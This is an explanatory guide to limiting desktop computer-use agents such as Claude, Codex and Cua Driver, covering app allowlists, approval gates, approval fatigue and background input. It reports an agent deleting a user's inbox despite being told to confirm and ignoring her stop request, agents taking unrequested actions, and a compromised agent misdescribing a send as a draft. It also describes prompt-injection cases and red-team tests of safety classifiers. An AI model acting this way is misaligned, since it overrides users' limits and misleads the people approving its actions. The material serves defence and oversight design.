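In the simplest case, Claude clicks a link in an approved mail app, and the page loads even if the user never approved the browser. Loading the page can be enough for an attack to succeed. For example, a link that confirms a change of address as soon as it opens will work in a browser where the user is signed in, even if Claude can't see the result. The best remedy is to let the agent read the email but not click in it, which OpenWork and Cua allow. Claude users can temporarily set their default browser to one with no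 saved log-ins, so that links open there.

Blocking an app has a similar gap. Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a denied app indirectly through an allowed one. On a Mac, for example, the Share menu in many programs can send a file through Messages, so denying access to Messages doesn't guarantee that the agent can't send one. If an unwanted message would be a serious problem, the user can sign out of the messaging account or give the agent a separate account on the computer.

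A password the user copies can also reach an approved app through the shared clipboard. In Claude Code's terminal version, the user can refuse a request that includes clipboard access. OpenAI describes no equivalent option for Codex, so it is safer for the user not to copy anything secret while Codex is working. A password manager that fills in log-ins directly also helps. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a 1Password integration that does this without putting the password into the model's context.

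Screenshots can include apps the user never approved. If the agent captures the whole display, it can see private messages in notification banners. Strangers can exploit this, because anyone who can text the user can then put text in front of the model. Capturing single windows avoids this problem. OpenWork captures only the window the user selected, and Cua's manifest has a setting, `desktop.display: false`, that rules out full-display captures. OpenWork also masks standard password fields, but it may miss custom ones.

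It's harder to know what Claude captures. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes hiding the user's other windows, which keeps them out of the capture. But this probably applies only to the older mode, because the user's windows have to stay visible in the background mode covered by 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*. Until Anthropic explains what a background capture contains, it's safer for the user to close private windows and turn on Do Not Disturb before Claude starts.

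A file manager can reach almost everything on the disk, so approving Finder to let Claude click one desktop icon also gives it access to a folder of tax records, for example. It's better to open the needed file by hand and approve only the app that displays it. Even then, an approved app usually has an Open or Attach command that can reach other folders. Cua's manifest can limit which folders the driver reads and writes, but this probably doesn't restrict an app's own Open window, because the app, not the driver, reads the file. If the agent must not read certain files, the account it works in shouldn't have access to them.

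Browsers are the largest gap in app permissions, because approving one can give the agent access to every account the user is signed in to. Anthropic makes browsers view-only for computer use, but Claude can still read a bank page that is open. Anthropic directs Claude to use websites through either a browser inside the desktop app, whose profile has none of the user's saved log-ins or history, or an extension in the user's own Chrome. The extension shares Chrome's log-ins, so Anthropic recommends using it in a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

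A separate profile works with the extension because the user can install the extension in that profile alone. It works less well with an app allowlist, because two Chrome profiles are still one app and an agent with permission to operate Chrome may be able to click in either. For desktop control, a different browser is safer. OpenAI lets users set a default browser for Codex, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that keeps its state separate from the user's regular browser. Any of these options becomes less safe as the user signs in to more accounts in it.

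Website lists can fail for the same reason. Cua's driver won't start with a manifest that combines a list of permitted websites with general tools such as `click`, because those tools work on whatever tab is open. Cua recommends running browser work and desktop work in separate drivers. OpenAI's enterprise controls also separate website rules from desktop app rules. An administrator who blocks a site for Codex's browser tools should also block ordinary browsers in the desktop app rules, or Codex may be able to reach the site by operating Chrome as an app.

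Finally, permanent approvals accumulate. A user might choose "Always allow" for Mail in May and for Slack in June, for two unrelated jobs. By July, an instruction planted in an email can make Codex post something in Slack without triggering an app prompt. Anthropic explains that an injection attack requires an agent that reads content from outsiders and can do something harmful. Approvals that are reasonable separately may together meet both conditions.

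The remedy is to approve apps for one job at a time and regularly clear the list of saved approvals. In the ChatGPT desktop app, this list is called "Always-allowed apps" and is under Settings > Computer use. Enterprise administrators can stop people from saving approvals. These measures lead to more prompts, and people who see too many start to accept them without reading.

### The narrowest list for the invoice job

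If the agent needs only three amounts from emailed invoices, the user can type them into the task and leave the mail program off the list of allowed apps. With thirty invoices a week, it makes sense to let the agent read the email.

The agent needs to read Mail, and to read and change the accounting program. Cua's sample manifest applies one list of tools to every app it names, so putting both apps in one file would also let the agent click and type in Mail. Using two drivers with separate manifests avoids this. The file below, an untested adaptation of Cua's sample, is for the accounting program on a Mac. The name after `bundle_id` is a placeholder for the program's real identifier.

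```yaml
version: 3
expires_after: 1h
idle_timeout: 10m

allow:
  tools:
    - start_session
    - end_session
    - launch_app
    - get_window_state
    - click
    - type_text

resources:
  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.example.Accounting
      launch: true
      windows: all

  desktop:
    display: false
```

The file for Mail is the same except that the identifier is `com.apple.mail` and the list leaves out `click` and `type_text`. The user opens the supplier's email in its own window beforehand. The agent can read any link or request for a reply in the email, but it has no tool for acting on either in Mail.

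The agent can still enter something wrong in the accounts. A policy file for the accounting driver can restrict what it types to amounts of money:

```yaml
allow:
  tools:
    - start_session
    - end_session
    - launch_app
    - get_window_state
    - click
  rules:
    - tool: type_text
      constraints:
        text:
          pattern: "^[0-9]{1,5}\\.[0-9]{2}$"
```

A rule that lets the agent type only numbers with a decimal point allows 1450.00 but blocks a new supplier name or an eight-digit bank account number. It doesn't catch swapped digits, such as 1540.00 for 1450.00, or stop the agent from clicking Delete.

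Cua recommends testing a manifest before leaving the agent unattended. The user can run the tests from the command line, without a model. They should do this before adding the policy file, because the driver checks the policy first and its error message could hide the manifest's.

| Test on the accounting driver | Command | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted call | `cua-driver call launch_app '{"bundle_id":"com.example.Accounting"}'` | Succeeds without a prompt |
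| Messaging app | `cua-driver call launch_app '{"bundle_id":"com.apple.MobileSMS"}'` | `bounded_resource_outside_manifest` |
| Unlisted tool | `cua-driver call list_apps '{}'` | `permission_denied` |

The first two commands use the same tool, so only the app differs. If the Messages command returns `permission_denied` instead, `launch_app` is probably missing from the manifest, and the test hasn't checked the app restriction. If Messages opens, the command may have gone to another driver running in standard mode. The user should shut that driver down, since an agent connected to it could type into any window. The user should then repeat the Messages test with `get_window_state` while a Messages window is open, because the privacy risk comes from reading the window. On the Mail driver, `click` should return `permission_denied`.

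Claude and Codex users can't call the tools directly, so they have to test the limits by asking the agent to use an app. In Claude's desktop app, a user can approve Mail and the accounting program, put Messages on the denied list, and ask Claude to open Messages. The software should refuse without showing a prompt. Asking Codex for an app that isn't on the "Always allow" list should produce a prompt. If the user then asks for Terminal, Codex should refuse.

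To test whether a restriction works, the user needs to see the agent try to open a restricted app, such as Messages, and the software block it. If the agent declines to try, the test shows only how the model behaved that time. In Claude Code's desktop app, the "Verbose" transcript view shows every tool call.

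## Requiring approval for consequential actions

Once Mail is on the allowlist, the agent may be able to read an invoice, draft a reply, send it or empty the mailbox. The invoice job only requires reading. OpenWork warns that an agent with access to an app can still save files and send messages. Its narrower permissions help only partly, because an agent allowed to use the buttons in a mail window can press Send as well as Reply.

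An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person to approve an action. It works only if software enforces the wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, so nothing blocked the deletions when the model ignored it.

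### Which actions should wait for a person

Whether an action needs approval depends mostly on whether the user can undo it and whether it affects anyone else. The table applies these criteria to the mailbox and the accounts. The last column contains suggestions, not any product's defaults.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Effect on other people | Suggested gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes | None | None |
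| Archive an email | Yes | None | None |
| Save a draft entry in the accounts | Yes, until someone posts it | None yet | One check of the whole batch |
| Send an email | Rarely | Yes | Every time |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Yes | Every time, and the user makes the payment |
| Empty the Bin | Only from a backup | Sometimes | Every time |
| Share a folder or forward all mail | The access, but not copies already made | Yes | Every time |
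| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Yes | Every time |

A change to bank details is easy to mistake for a harmless one because the user can correct it in seconds, but a thief needs the details to stay wrong only until the next payment. Changes to access can also do harm before anyone reverses them. A forwarding rule takes one click to remove, but by then it may have copied a month of mail to a stranger.

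Reading doesn't fit the table well because it changes nothing in the app, but the user can't take back what the model's provider has already received. It makes more sense to decide before the job starts what the agent may read than to approve each message separately.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on making such agents reliable in use, has a similar list: money transfers, deletion, passwords and other credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders. It calls for a definite rule for each, though the level of oversight can vary. It also recommends steering the agent towards reversible steps, such as saving drafts, doing trial runs and using a recycle bin. This often removes the need for a prompt. If the agent saves thirty invoices as drafts, the user can check them in one list and post them, which is quicker than answering thirty prompts and makes an odd figure easier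 to spot.

### Gates in current products

OpenAI says that Codex "may also ask" before taking sensitive or disruptive actions in desktop apps, but doesn't list those actions. A user therefore can't count on being asked before Codex clicks Send.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude's browser extension needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic prohibits some other actions altogether, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting data. Sending a message is in neither category, although the guide advises users to stay close when Claude sends messages as them. These rules may not help on the desktop, since Anthropic warns that computer use skips the permission checks on other Cowork tools. Once a user approves Mail for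 Claude, it is safest to assume that Claude can send messages without asking.

An approval step can let the user change an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back so that a person can change the details first. If the agent has chosen the wrong supplier, for example, the second kind lets the user correct the name without restarting the job.

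Time-limited approvals restrict how long a mistaken approval lasts. OpenWork's expire after 15 minutes, so an approval given for one job won't still apply hours later. But an agent can send a lot of email in 15 minutes, so a time limit doesn't replace requiring approval before sending.

Automatic action review replaces some approval prompts with a second model that checks what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model is a classifier that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checking for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for most paid plans in August, and an October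 update extended it to most Claude apps.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer in Codex that examines only requests that already need approval. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk requests also need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and the policy denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

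OpenAI's examples of reviewable requests are commands that leave the sandbox, blocked network requests and calls to connected services. They don't include clicks in desktop apps, which are much harder to review. When an agent sends email through a connector, the request contains the name of the operation, the recipient and the text. A click may contain only a position on the screen. The driver can look up that position in the accessibility tree and find a button labelled "Send", but if the button is an icon without a label, the driver can't determine what it does. In Apple Mail, the agent can also send a message with a keyboard shortcut instead of clicking the button.

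For payments and other serious actions, it is safer to have the app or service enforce the approval. A bank can require confirmation on the user's phone. If the agent uses an accounting login that can create payments but not release them, it cannot release a payment, whatever it clicks.

### What the user sees when a prompt arrives

To ask for approval, OpenWork opens a macOS window that names the app and the task. Claude's browser panel offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny", so a user asked about one action can just as easily turn off later prompts for that site. A user who started the job from a phone through Dispatch gets the notification on the phone and has to decide without the accounts in front of them.

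Approval prompts often describe a command without describing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents and filesystems, counts this as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. Its example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows anything in the script. A desktop equivalent would be a prompt to allow a click on "OK".

An approval prompt can be accurate but omit what the user needs to know to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent fill report.csv with the individual invoice rows instead. The agent then requests permission to email that file to the auditor. The recipient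 is right and the file name is ordinary, so a user who doesn't know how the agent made the file has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided whether to approve twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
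|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but with so few participants the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to be less alert.

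These volunteers had nothing else to do, and a well-informed decision still took them about half a minute. A prompt is harder to judge during other work. Someone in the middle of writing a letter hasn't watched the agent's earlier steps, has to work out which job the prompt belongs to, and wants to get back to the letter. Watching the agent doesn't fully solve this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative interfaces, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

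If an approval prompt takes keyboard focus while the user is typing a letter, pressing Enter for a new line can approve a payment by accident. The prompt should stay in the background until the user turns to it, and approving should take a deliberate click.

### How well people review prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read. The high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably fine.

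Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that this result favours. The testers also had no files of their own at stake, and someone protecting their own mailbox may read more carefully. Shell commands are also harder for most people to understand than "Send this email to Anna". Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites older research on security dialogues and Android permissions with similar findings on attention.

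Yan's study is closer to everyday desktop work. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

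Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% for those with the automatic filter and about 40% for those with standing rules. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in their group. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. But the automatic filter showed a similar problem: it caught all seven unrequested actions but left the decision to participants, who approved 46% of them.

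Showing an agent's steps more clearly doesn't reliably help users judge them more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent. A new design for showing the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. A wrong judgment is probably worse when the user is confident in it, because they won't check again.

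Settling on a plan before the agent starts gives better results. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision, but the plan did not help people to the same degree in correcting a problematic action already under way. For the invoice job, the plan could be to read three emails, create three draft entries and send nothing.

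### The case for fewer prompts and the case for more

Too many approval prompts lead people to turn them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who tire of clicking "approve" and switch to a setting that skips every check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with that setting, according to Anthropic's August figures. In 80 of the 290 reports in the filesystem paper, the user had approved everything in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The Singapore Consensus adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have replaced approving with watching, which is harder when the agent works behind another window.

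*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. It argues that sending too many decisions to a tired person can make the system less safe, and that an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one. On this view, requiring approval for every click is a weakness in the system.

There is also good evidence for asking users more often than many agents do. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at calculated points along the way. The 48 participants finished 13.5% sooner with the intermediate checks, and 39 preferred them. Each check was also quicker, since it covered only the most recent steps. The saving was about 29% when the agent went wrong early, because people had less work to redo. For late errors, the extra checks took slightly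 more time than they saved. The study's model counts only time, so it doesn't account for the consequences of a payment that takes two seconds and can't be reversed.

Automatic review also makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for an earlier version of the check, which wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic hired to attack the check, got 12% of its synthetic attacks past it, and 7% after improvements. These tests used coding sessions, and a classifier that judges commands well may do worse with a screenshot of an accounting program.

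Prompts should therefore be rare enough that people read them, and they should cover the actions in the table that always need approval. The invoice job needs two decisions from the user, one on the plan and one on the finished list of drafts. Any other prompt, such as a request to send an email, stands out.

### Measured success rates for prompt injection

An app allowlist doesn't stop a planted instruction that uses only approved apps, so the approval gate is often the last defence against it. The more often such attacks get past the model, the more of them the gate has to stop.

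Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 attack scenarios and tried each one 10 times against every set-up, making 720 attempts per set-up. The planted instructions were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft. In some tasks the agent received text, and in others it worked in a browser through screenshots. The versions tested date from July 2026.

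| Agent and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | None |
| The same models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The comparison between companies needs caution. Anthropic paid for the test, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. The comparison within each product is more useful. Automatic review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than two-thirds.

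None of these tests used desktop apps, so an agent reading a mail program through the accessibility tree may be more or less vulnerable than one in a browser. The attackers also repeated the same attacks without adapting them. Someone who can watch a particular agent fail, rewrite the email and try again will probably do better.

If all 720 attempts were independent, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. They weren't fully independent, because each scenario ran ten times. Treating each of the 72 scenarios as a single attempt raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits are rough calculations, not figures from Trajectory Labs.

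### How small rates add up

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of resisting a hundred independent attacks, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, if each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
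|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

An encounter here means an attack that the agent reads, not every email it opens. An agent that handles thirty invoices a week reads about 1,560 emails a year. If one in a thousand contained an attack, which is only an assumption, the agent would encounter one or two attacks a year. At a 1% success rate, the yearly risk of a successful attack would be about 1.6%. A company with a hundred such agents would encounter about 156 attacks a year, with a 79% chance that at least one would succeed.

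Real encounters aren't fully independent. An email that fails against a model today will probably fail again tomorrow, which makes the table too pessimistic for one user who receives the same attack repeatedly. But an email that works once is likely to work on every agent that uses the same model, so a company may go from no incidents to dozens in a day.

How much an approval gate lowers these figures depends on how many bad actions it catches. If the risk is 1% per encounter, a reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces the risk over 100 encounters from 63% to about 58%. A check that stops 89% reduces it to about 10%. These catch rates come from dangerous shell commands, so the results are only illustrative for desktop work. Still, adding a person who clicks "Allow" by habit reduces the risk very little.

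### Forged and misleading approval requests

An attacker who can influence the agent may also be able to mislead the user about what they are approving. The agent might describe sending a file as saving it, which can also happen without an attacker if the model misidentifies its own action. A web page or document might display a box that looks like the agent's approval window. Or the details might change after the user approves, so that an email goes to a different address.

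Users are poor at noticing when a compromised agent is deceiving them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people in realistic scenarios, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

The defence is to build the prompt from the actual action, not the model's description of it. In Hossain and colleagues' proposed design, a separate recorder supplies the details of the tool, file and recipient without using the agent's account, and the approval applies only to those exact details. In tests with two small open models and scripted attacks, an automatic gate using the same recorded evidence cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7 in 120 attacked runs. The gate disrupted legitimate work slightly, and much more when the records were incomplete. On a desktop they usually would be, because apps don't report which data went into which file.

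A desktop driver can still do part of this by reading the window's title, the button's label and the address in the recipient field just before the click, and putting them in the prompt. After the user approves, it should read them again and cancel if anything differs, which also catches a window that has simply changed in the meantime. The prompt should show the full email address, since a sender can choose any display name. It should also identify any text that comes from the document, since a file can be named "approved by finance.pdf" without finance having approved it.

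The agent must not be able to press its own Approve button. Codex and OpenWork both refuse to operate their own windows, which is a good reason to prefer them to a home-made set-up that shows approval prompts in an ordinary dialog box on the same desktop.

Users can test an approval gate with two of their own email addresses. They ask the agent to send a harmless message from one to the other, and to describe the action in any approval request as saving a draft. A reliable prompt will still show that the action is a send and give the recipient's full address. If the prompt describes the action as saving a draft, the description comes from the model, and an attacker could write it too. If the message arrives without a prompt, the product has no gate on sending. Repeating the test with the app's keyboard shortcut for Send can show whether the gate covers only the Send button.

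## How background input works and when an agent takes the foreground

When the agent enters 1,450.00 in the accounting program, the driver can deliver the figure in three ways. It can send keystrokes through the global input stream, which also carries input from the real mouse and keyboard. It can send them to one program or window. Or it can use the accessibility tree to set the value of the Amount field directly. This choice largely determines whether the user can keep writing the letter undisturbed.

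### Three routes into an app

The global input stream works with the most apps, because every app has to accept ordinary mouse and keyboard input. But the operating system sends a click to whatever is at that point on the screen, and a keystroke to whatever has the focus. The driver therefore has to bring the accounting program to the front before sending input, and each click it sends moves the user's pointer.

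Addressed events avoid both problems. On macOS, these events are addressed to a running program. Bonacci found that a click sent this way doesn't move the pointer, and that keystrokes reach only the chosen program. If the agent types 1,450.00, the number therefore can't end up in a letter open in a different program. If the letter and the agent's document are two windows of the same word processor, the address doesn't distinguish between them, so it's safer to use different programs. On Windows, the driver can address a single window. However, some apps ignore addressed events.

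Some apps also respond only when they are active. Activating an app on macOS normally directs input to it and raises its window. Bonacci's driver uses undocumented macOS functions to direct input to the app without raising its window. Nous Research warns in its documentation for Hermes Agent, which uses Cua Driver, that Apple can change these functions in any update. A Mac that passes a background test may therefore fail it after an update.

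An accessibility action names a control and an operation, such as "press Save". *OpenGCUA* notes that this method needs no coordinates, doesn't raise the window and never moves the user's pointer. But it works only on controls that the app exposes. A drawing canvas, for example, may appear in the accessibility tree as one large object with nothing inside it to press.

### macOS, Windows, X11 and Wayland

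Linux has two main window systems, the older X11 and the newer Wayland, and background input works very differently on each. The table is based on Cua's *How Cua Driver works* and *Platform support*, so it describes what one driver can do, though several of the limits come from the operating systems.

| System | Accessibility actions | Addressed input in the background | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
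| macOS | Yes | Yes, to a program | Some apps accept only the global stream |
| Windows | Yes | Yes, to a window | Some controls ignore it, and apps running as administrator are off limits |
| Linux X11 | Yes | Yes, to a window | Some apps reject synthetic events |
| Linux Wayland | Yes | Generally no | Depends on the compositor |

According to Cua's *Troubleshoot*, a minimised window on a Mac ignores the Return, Space and Tab keys. Apps built with SwiftUI, one of Apple's toolkits, lose most of their accessibility tree when their window is on another Space (a separate desktop that the user can switch to). Apps built with the older AppKit don't. The user can avoid both problems by leaving the accounting program open behind the letter.

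Windows is harder because its apps use several generations of toolkits. *Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) lists actions that still need the global input stream, including clicks by position in Chromium (the software behind Chrome and Edge) and drags in some business apps. Capturing a covered window is also difficult. One method returns a black picture for newer apps, and the last resort copies that part of the screen, which may show the window on top instead. Cua marks such captures so that the model can ignore them.

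OpenAI's agent took the pointer at its Windows launch, but Bonacci's driver shows that Windows doesn't force every agent to do so.

On Wayland, a program called the compositor draws the windows and controls which one receives input. An ordinary program can't send raw clicks or keystrokes to a covered window that lacks focus. This deliberate restriction protects users from malicious programs and from agents' mistakes. Cua's driver can still press buttons and fill in fields that appear in the accessibility tree. If a field isn't in the tree, the driver returns `background_unavailable` instead of sending keystrokes, which could end up in the window the user is working in.

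Cua's Linux support varies by desktop. Cua has tested the Sway compositor most thoroughly, lists KDE as experimental, and offers an optional plugin for Hyprland that gives agents their own input devices. Some apps don't recognise these extra devices, and on Hyprland an action that takes the foreground doesn't give the focus back. Older X11 apps that run on Wayland through a compatibility layer, XWayland, can still receive events addressed to them.

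### Cua's order of attempts

Cua publishes the order in which an agent should try these routes:

1. **Control:** Act on a named control through the accessibility tree. This is the only route on which the driver can check the result itself.
2. **Pixel:** Click a position in a picture of the window, still in the background. For typing, the driver first clicks the given position to select the field.
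3. **Web page:** In a browser tab, use the browser tools, which work on the page's structure and don't need the focus.
4. **Foreground:** Raise the window, deliver that one action and restore the previous app.

The driver doesn't work through this list by itself. Each response tells the agent what happened and may recommend another route, and the agent decides whether to take it. The `effect` field has one of five values:

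- `confirmed` means that the driver read the change back through the accessibility tree.
- `unverifiable` means that the driver can't tell.
- `suspected_noop` means that the action probably did nothing.
- `partial` means that only part of it took effect.
- `refused` means that the driver didn't carry it out.

A second field, `escalation`, recommends `px`, `page` or `foreground` and gives a reason.

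If the agent sets the Amount field and gets `unverifiable` with the recommendation `px`, it should look at the window before trying again. If the first attempt worked, typing the figure again could leave 1450.001450.00 in the field. Similarly, repeating Save could create a duplicate entry, and repeating Send would email the supplier twice. Cua tells developers to have the agent observe the window again after any result other than `confirmed`.

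After some refusals, the agent can try the same route again. For example, the code `stale_element_token` means that the agent's reference to a control is out of date, and the agent can get a new one by looking at the window again. An agent that moves down the list after every refusal will take the foreground more often than it needs to.

### Why a delivered event doesn't prove a change

The driver can confirm that it sent an event, but not that the app acted on it. Many desktop apps are built with web technology, including Slack and other apps that use the Electron framework. These apps can return a new value through the accessibility tree without having applied it. The driver would then read 1450.00 from the Amount field while the app still held the old figure. Cua therefore reports such writes as `unverifiable` even when the value it reads back looks right.

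Other failures are easier to see but still produce a success message. Cua's *Known limits*, which covers the driver's first version, describes how a call to press Return in a minimised window returned success but left the field unchanged, and the Mac sometimes beeped. Setting the field's value directly and pressing a Save button through the accessibility tree avoids this.

On Windows, an app running as administrator can cause a similar problem. The operating system blocks clicks from ordinary programs, but Nous Research reports that the click still "reports success while doing nothing". The screenshot also looks normal. Cua says its driver refuses such targets, but it still lists a proper test of this case as open work. If the accounting program has to run as administrator, it's better to assume that background control won't work.

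An action can also do the wrong thing. On a Mac, a right-click sent by position to a web page in Chrome arrives as a left-click. An agent trying to bring up a link's menu may open the link instead, and a link in a supplier's email could lead to a phishing page. Cua recommends right-clicking the control through the accessibility tree where possible.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found related faults across agent software. Some tools accepted a task as complete without evidence from the app. In one desktop agent, the screenshot showed the intended target but not which window would receive a click there, so the click went to the wrong layer.

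Even `confirmed` can show only that the Amount field contains 1450.00, not that the accounting program has saved the entry. To check that, the agent has to save the entry, close it and reopen it. For a batch of invoices, comparing the program's list of entries with the emails is quicker and also catches duplicates.

### When the foreground changes hands

Canvas apps and games most clearly require the foreground. The 3D program Blender, the Unity editor and most native games ignore input addressed to a single program, so Cua advises using the foreground for them "while nobody is using the machine". The same applies to controls that respond only to the global input stream.

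Opening an app can also interrupt the user, because a newly launched app may raise its own window even without a command from the driver. Cua mentions this in its introductory exercise and tells users to watch their own window, focus and pointer, since the agent can answer correctly without having stayed in the background. To avoid this interruption in the invoice job, the user can open Mail and the accounting program before starting the letter.

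Dialogs make it harder to predict when an app will come to the foreground. On X11, Cua has to bring Chrome or Edge to the foreground to handle the browser's dialogs. An app may also bring itself forward to show a warning, such as "This invoice number already exists". The agent caused the warning, but the app raised the window, so a log of the driver's actions might not include a foreground action.

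Finally, a driver may fall back to the foreground automatically. The first version of Cua Driver did this on the Mac when it recognised a canvas app. It activated the app, sent the click through the global input stream and returned focus "within a frame or two", but the user's pointer visibly jumped.

Even if an agent takes the focus for only a frame or two, some of the user's typing can go to the wrong app. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second. If a click takes the focus away for two frames on a 60 Hz screen, about 33 milliseconds, the chance that a keystroke falls in that interval is roughly one in six. Thirty such clicks would divert about five keystrokes. This probably doesn't matter in a game, but in an accounting program a stray Enter could confirm an entry.

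### Falling back, asking or refusing

With automatic fallback, the task continues and the user finds out about the change when the pointer moves. Cua's first version reported the change only in its response to the agent, as `dispatch: "hid_tap"`, which gave the user no advance warning.

On macOS 15 or later, Claude asks for permission the first time a task needs the full screen in each session, so the user can finish a sentence before agreeing. Anthropic describes only one request per session, so Claude may take the screen again later in that session without asking. Starting a new session for a new job limits how long the permission lasts.

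Hermes Agent ties approvals more closely to the route, so an approval for background clicks never covers foreground clicks. If nobody can answer an approval request, as in a scheduled run, Hermes blocks the action. The user can remove this protection by granting permission permanently or turning approvals off.

When Cua's driver can't perform an action in the background, it now refuses by default and returns `background_unavailable`. The caller must then explicitly request the foreground for that action. In a typical set-up the caller is the agent, so in Cua's standard mode the model can resend the action with `delivery_mode: "foreground"` without any prompt from Cua. The default therefore protects the user from an accidental takeover, but not from one the model chooses deliberately. The developer has to add that protection, for example by having the agent's software hold every foreground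 request until the user approves it.

On Wayland, asking for the foreground doesn't always help, because some desktops don't let the driver use it either. The agent then has to leave the task unfinished. This is annoying, but an unfinished invoice is easier to fix than one containing text meant for a letter.

Refusing or asking each time is the better default on a shared desktop. Automatic fallback makes sense when the agent has the desktop to itself.

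### Collisions with the focus intact

Suppose the user and the agent are both editing the same document. The agent reads a paragraph and starts preparing a correction. Meanwhile, the user adds a sentence to that paragraph. The agent then replaces the paragraph with its corrected version, which deletes the user's sentence even though the focus never moved and every keystroke reached the right window. Undo may not help much, because many editors keep one history for the whole document, so pressing it could reverse the agent's last change instead of the user's.

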